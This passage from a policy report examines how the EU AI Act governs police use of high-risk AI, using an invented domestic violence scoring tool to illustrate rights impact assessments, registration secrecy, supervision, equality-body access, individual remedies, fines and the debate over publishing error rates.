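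An unnecessary call from police may endanger a woman as well as intrude on her privacy. If her partner answers the phone or sees a police car outside, the contact could provoke an attack. An assessor who had worked in a shelter might therefore rate the severity of that harm as "high" or "very high" and insist that the woman choose how police contact her.

### What practitioners missed

FRA's fieldwork suggests that few organisations assess AI this thoroughly. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden who developed, used or studied AI in high-risk areas. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias.

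Only six of the interviews concerned law enforcement: one with a provider, two with deployers and three with experts. They covered software that estimates whether a complaint to the police is false and a tool that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending, violence and self-harm. The provider and one of the deployers knew of no particular risk to fundamental rights. None of the interviewees, who had all worked with the tools or studied them, mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right to a defence, even though one of the tools could lead police to treat a victim of theft as a fraudster. Six interviews are too few to show how common such gaps are, and the duty to assess did not yet apply.

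The other deployer, who used the prison tool, mentioned bias but said two audits had found none in the tool's variables. An expert told FRA that the tool seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. Both statements may be true, since variables that each look neutral can together work against one group. The invented force would have made the same mistake if it had accepted the supplier's figures on how often flags are right without asking how many women the software missed in each group.

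One expert reported that the deployer of the false-complaint software had carried out no assessment because it believed that the software processed no personal data. Another expert disagreed. A FRIA is required whether or not the software processes personal data, so it should catch this kind of error. An expert who had helped develop the software considered its risks very limited because officers are also biased when they judge complaints without it. That comparison may be fair, but only if someone has measured the officers' bias.

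FRA also found that interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. It was mostly unclear why they had chosen a particular measure, how well it worked or whether anyone had tested it. Deployers did not always act on the problems they measured. One deployer in recruitment checked its system for bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new processes, measures or policies. A stopping rule that sets a number and names a person makes that outcome less likely, because the named person has to make a decision once the count reaches ten.

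### What helped

Direct questions seem to help people recognise risks. Several of FRA's interviewees saw a risk only after the interviewer named a right. One deployer of a school system then agreed that it should look at children's rights. This is weak evidence, since people may agree with an interviewer out of politeness, but it supports templates that list the rights most likely to matter for a given kind of tool. Many interviewees outside law enforcement asked for a template or questionnaire. One deployer in asylum wanted practical instructions, not "something halfway vague like 'confirmation bias is bad'". Those in law enforcement disagreed about whether an assessment was necessary.

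A long list of rights can also slow an assessment down. One expert who assesses systems for clients sometimes uses the Dutch government's template, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). The expert's organisation has also developed a simpler model with questions about 50 rights. The assessor first establishes what the system does and where it is used, then excludes the irrelevant rights. This saves time, but the assessor needs to know the field well. Someone who thought of the domestic violence software as a tool for sorting paperwork might wrongly exclude the right to life.

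In the Netherlands, Utrecht University and a government IT team tested FRAIA with public bodies and reported the results in 2024. According to FRA, some of these bodies lacked the expertise to carry out such an assessment. A better template would therefore solve only part of the problem. Two of the pilot's researchers, Iris Muis and Julia Straatman, later contributed to ECNL's guide.

Another expert told FRA that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal nobody seemed to have asked whether the system violated fundamental rights, and that anyone who had asked would probably have decided not to use it. This is speculation, and it assumes that whoever asks can also stop the project. In the invented force, an analyst might discover the gap for women born abroad months after the chief officer has announced the launch date.

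Drawing on trials of its model on real cases, the Catalan Data Protection Authority also recommends involving an organisation's own experts throughout, in teams that cover AI, fundamental rights and risk management. The authority wrote this in an award entry, so it had reason to stress what went well, but the advice fits the example. An analyst can calculate that the software misses half the assaulted women in group B, and a lawyer can say which right that affects. The force would probably also need an officer who takes these reports at night to explain what colleagues do when the screen shows no flag.

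## Who sees the assessments and who enforces the duties

In the domestic violence example, the police force's assessment states that the software missed half of the women born abroad who were later severely assaulted. The force sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority and registers its use of the software in an EU database. Hardly anyone else will see that figure unless the force or the authority shares it.

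### What goes into the EU database

Article 49 requires public authorities to register their use of almost any high-risk system listed in Annex III before they start using it. Most of the registration database is open to the public, but in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, police systems under points 1 and 6 go into a secure, non-public section. Only the European Commission and the national authorities that supervise police AI can access that section.

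The police entry is also shorter. Annex VIII, Section C, lists five items that public bodies normally enter, but police enter only the first three: the force's contact details, those of the person submitting the entry, and a link to the provider's own entry. They leave out the summaries of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), so the FRIA summary is missing even from the section that the public cannot read. The July 2026 amendments did not change this.

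| Information in the database | Welfare office that scores benefit claims | Police force that scores victims |
|---|---|---|
| Section | Public | Non-public |
| Name and purpose of the software | Yes | Yes |
| Data it uses and how it works | Yes | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No |
| Summary of the FRIA | Yes | No |
| Summary of the DPIA | Yes, where one is required | No |

A supervisor in another country who looked up the domestic violence software would find an entry that gives its purpose and the countries where it is available, but nothing about the women it missed. The supervisor could ask colleagues in those countries about them.

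On a literal reading, the force has to link to an entry that it is not allowed to open, so the supplier may have to send it the link. If a supplier claims that a police tool is exempt from the high-risk rules under Article 6(3), the tool's entry is also in the non-public section, so a force choosing software has to ask the supplier about it. The entry does not include which of the four conditions for exemption the supplier relies on, but supervisors can find out by requesting the supplier's documented assessment.

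Software that prioritises emergency calls falls under point 5(d), which the secrecy rule does not list. A police control room that uses it would therefore have to register its use in the public section and include a summary of its FRIA.

### Who supervises the police

Under Article 74(8), the supervisor that member states designate for police AI must be either a data protection authority or another body that meets the Law Enforcement Directive's conditions for such authorities, including independence. An inspectorate that takes orders from the interior minister would not qualify.

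Some tools will have two supervisors. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider when one company or group developed both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it. If a police force buys an evidence tool from such a company, the AI Office supervises the supplier and the national authority supervises the force. The two supervisors would have to work together if examiners missed errors partly because of the tool's poor screen and partly because of their workload.

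For risk scores and the other uses in point 6, providers assess their own compliance before sale, without an outside body. Providers of biometric systems sometimes need an outside certificate. When the customer is a police force, the authority that issues the certificate also supervises the system afterwards, so it may have to find fault with software it approved.

The market surveillance authority can demand the provider's documentation, its training and test data and, as a last resort, the source code. If a system breaks the rules, the authority can order the provider or the police force to correct the problem, or have the system withdrawn. Article 82 also lets the authority act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. The gap for women born abroad might justify such action.

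These powers give police forces a reason to write vague assessments. The authority must evaluate a system once it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. "Missed 25 of 50 women born abroad" could be sufficient reason, but "performance may vary between groups" probably is not. An authority could reduce the incentive to be vague by asking every force for the same figures.

### Urgent use without the usual checks

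When an authority approves a system under Article 46(1), before the usual conformity checks are complete, the force may be exempt from notifying its FRIA. The authority would then know about the system but might not know whom the force expected it to harm. The approval is temporary, and the authority may give it only if it concludes that the system meets the technical requirements, including those in Article 14.

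In a justified emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life, police can start without this approval if they request it during or after use without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. The exemption from notification mentions only cases with prior approval, and police must carry out the assessment before use in either case.

AI might help in some such emergencies, for example if police use a face search to find an abducted child. *Automating Authority*, an April 2025 study by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, therefore goes too far in calling it highly doubtful that any AI system could deal with them. It is harder to see why police would need to use unchecked software for that search if they could already have bought a checked product.

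### Access for equality bodies

Article 77 gives national bodies that enforce fundamental rights under EU law, such as equality bodies, access to documentation. Under the old wording, they could request it themselves and had to inform the market surveillance authority. The European Parliament and Council changed the procedure in July 2026, so the bodies now send their requests to that authority. It must give them what they need for their work without undue delay, obtaining it from the police force or the supplier if necessary. According to the recitals, the bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the police directly.

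The new procedure makes equality bodies more dependent on the supervisor, but they can now request "information" as well as documents, and the supervisor has to cooperate closely with them. If the documents do not show whether the software discriminates, an equality body can still ask the supervisor to organise a technical test.

An equality body can only ask about software it knows of, and it has no access to the non-public section of the database. The supervisor must inform it if an evaluation reveals risks to fundamental rights, or if a provider reports a serious incident that infringes them. If neither happens, the equality body could ask the supervisor for a list of the systems police have registered, and the supervisor would struggle to argue that the equality body did not need it.

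Article 78 requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets, investigations and security interests. Before disclosing information about police AI that they exchanged in confidence, supervisors must consult the police force and the authority that supplied the information if disclosure would endanger security. This does not give the force a veto. When police develop their own software, the technical documentation stays on their premises. The supervisor's staff can see or copy it immediately on request, but only if they have the right security clearance.

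### Many authorities are still missing

The Act required each member state to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, by 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, 9 of the 27 had designated both by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had draft laws, had made announcements or had appointed one of the two, and 6 had designated neither. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight national contact points on the European Commission's list in March.

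CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* says, by contrast, that the member states complied. But a long list of authorities does not show that every state has designated one, because one state can designate many. Ireland alone designated some 15 (Euronews, 2025).

None of these counts shows how many states have chosen a supervisor for police AI. A state could be in the best group because it designated a regulator for consumer products, and still have no authority to receive a police FRIA. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the Commission may start infringement proceedings against states that designate no market surveillance authority. Europol and other EU bodies do not have this gap, because the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for them.

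### What an affected person can do

Where national law lets police keep their use of AI from the person concerned, that person can hardly ask for an explanation or complain.

Under Article 86, people can ask the force for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A woman refused urgent protection could ask whether the missing flag had influenced the officer, but she could not demand the software's formula.

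Article 86 covers only decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of" the system's output. If police send a reoffending score to a prosecutor and a judge orders detention, the police can argue that they made no decision. A suspect could ask a court to follow *SCHUFA* and treat a decisive score as the decision itself.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has no general exception for police. It does not apply where EU or national law restricts it, so its value to a suspect depends on the country. Statewatch overstates the restriction by listing the right among those that do not apply to law enforcement.

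Under Article 85, any person or organisation, including a women's shelter, can complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Article does not require it to issue a decision. The Law Enforcement Directive gives people who complain about the use of their own data a right to be told the outcome and to go to court, so a suspect has good reason to invoke both laws.

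Police staff may be the best source of information about a system that outsiders cannot see. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act, which could protect an officer who reported that colleagues approved matches without looking at them.

Articles 85 and 86 have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the grace period covers the high-risk systems that police already use, so a force can probably refuse to give an explanation under Article 86 for now. People can already complain under Article 85 about uses that Article 5 bans.

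### Fines for public bodies

The Act sets maximum fines of €35 million for breaking the bans in Article 5 and €15 million for breaching several other provisions, with higher limits for large companies. The €15 million maximum covers the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA under Article 27. Member states must still provide penalties for "any infringement", so a force that skips its assessment should face some consequence under national law. If it skips the assessment before using live facial recognition in public places, it arguably breaks the Article 5 ban, which carries the higher maximum.

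The Act has a similar gap for misleading assessments. It sets a fine of up to €7.5 million for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information "in reply to a request". The fine does not cover a force that omits its error rates from the template, because the force is not replying to a request, but it does apply if the authority then asks for the rates and the force gives a misleading answer.

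Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far such fines apply to its public bodies, including police forces. States made different decisions when data protection law gave them a similar choice. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act rules out fines against public authorities, while Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 allows them up to €1 million. Neither law determines what the country will do under the AI Act. For EU bodies such as Europol, the AI Act itself caps fines at €1.5 million for banned uses and €750,000 for other breaches.

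A fine takes money from a police budget that may also pay for victim protection, and the officials who ignored the rules do not pay it. An order to stop using the software affects the project directly. A state that exempts its police from fines can therefore still enforce the Act if its supervisor is willing to give such orders.

### The dispute over secrecy

Police argue for secrecy on the grounds that people who know how a system works can avoid it and that disclosure may compromise investigations. They pressed for exceptions while the Act was being negotiated. According to a Europol document quoted by Statewatch, an informal group of senior officers brought about "important changes" to the member states' position, including an exception from mandatory publication of police AI systems. The group may have overstated its influence, but the document shows that it wanted this exception.

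Statewatch argues that making police techniques a state secret "simply increases impunity", and that these systems will harm marginalised and racialised people most. The publication rules support its objection, since a police force does not have to publish the assessment summary required of a welfare office, even though its power to lock someone up is more serious than the office's power to stop payments.

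The police argument is weak for error rates. Suppose the force published that its software misses 30 per cent of assaulted women born in the country and 50 per cent of those born abroad. A violent man could do little with these figures, because he does not control how the software scores his partner. Similarly, a burglar who learned that face-search software wrongly matched older women more often than young men could not change his age or sex. Shelters and equality bodies, however, could use the figures on assaulted women to press the force to close the gap. Those figures might discourage women born abroad from reporting violence, so the force should also explain that an officer's concern is enough to secure urgent help.

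The case for secrecy is much stronger for the conditions under which face recognition fails. If a police force announced that matches became unreliable once a face was turned by a certain angle, a burglar could use that information to avoid being identified. But a defence lawyer whose client was arrested because of a match from such an image needs the same information. The force could withhold it from the public and disclose it in the criminal case.

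If a test showed that the people checking face matches accepted 20 per cent of the false matches planted to test them, publishing the result would not help anyone evade a camera. It might help defence lawyers challenge matches in court, but the inconvenience to prosecutors would not justify secrecy.

Some disclosure is clearly practical. The Metropolitan Police's public log of live facial recognition in London includes the match threshold, watchlist sizes and false alerts, so the force evidently did not consider these details too sensitive to publish. The log cannot show how many wanted people stayed away.

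### Redacted publication and independent review

Article 49(4) limits what goes into the EU database but does not forbid a police force from publishing its own assessment, as long as the force protects the supplier's trade secrets. The force could publish the software's purpose, error rates by group, the results of oversight tests and the complaint procedure, and black out the conditions under which the software fails. It should also check whether small numbers could identify anyone. If it broke down the 25 missed women born abroad by town and nationality, neighbours might recognise one of them.

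A force that redacts its own assessment before publication may black out whatever embarrasses it. An independent reader could compare the full and redacted versions and require a reason for each deletion. The supervisor under Article 74(8) is well placed to do this because it already receives the full template. Police may withhold sensitive operational data from some of their reports, but publishing an overall error rate would rarely jeopardise criminal proceedings.

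A state could instead keep the whole assessment secret and have the supervisor or an equality body publish only its conclusions. This protects police methods better, but the public then has to trust a reviewer whose evidence it cannot see. A shelter could check the two error rates if the reviewer published them, but it could not check a statement that the force had "adequate safeguards".

A police force could at least publish the name and purpose of each system it uses, which a public tender may already have revealed. Equality bodies would then know what to ask for, and suspects' lawyers would know that a face search might have led to an arrest. A force does not need a supervisor to publish this list, so it could do so even in a country that has not yet designated one.
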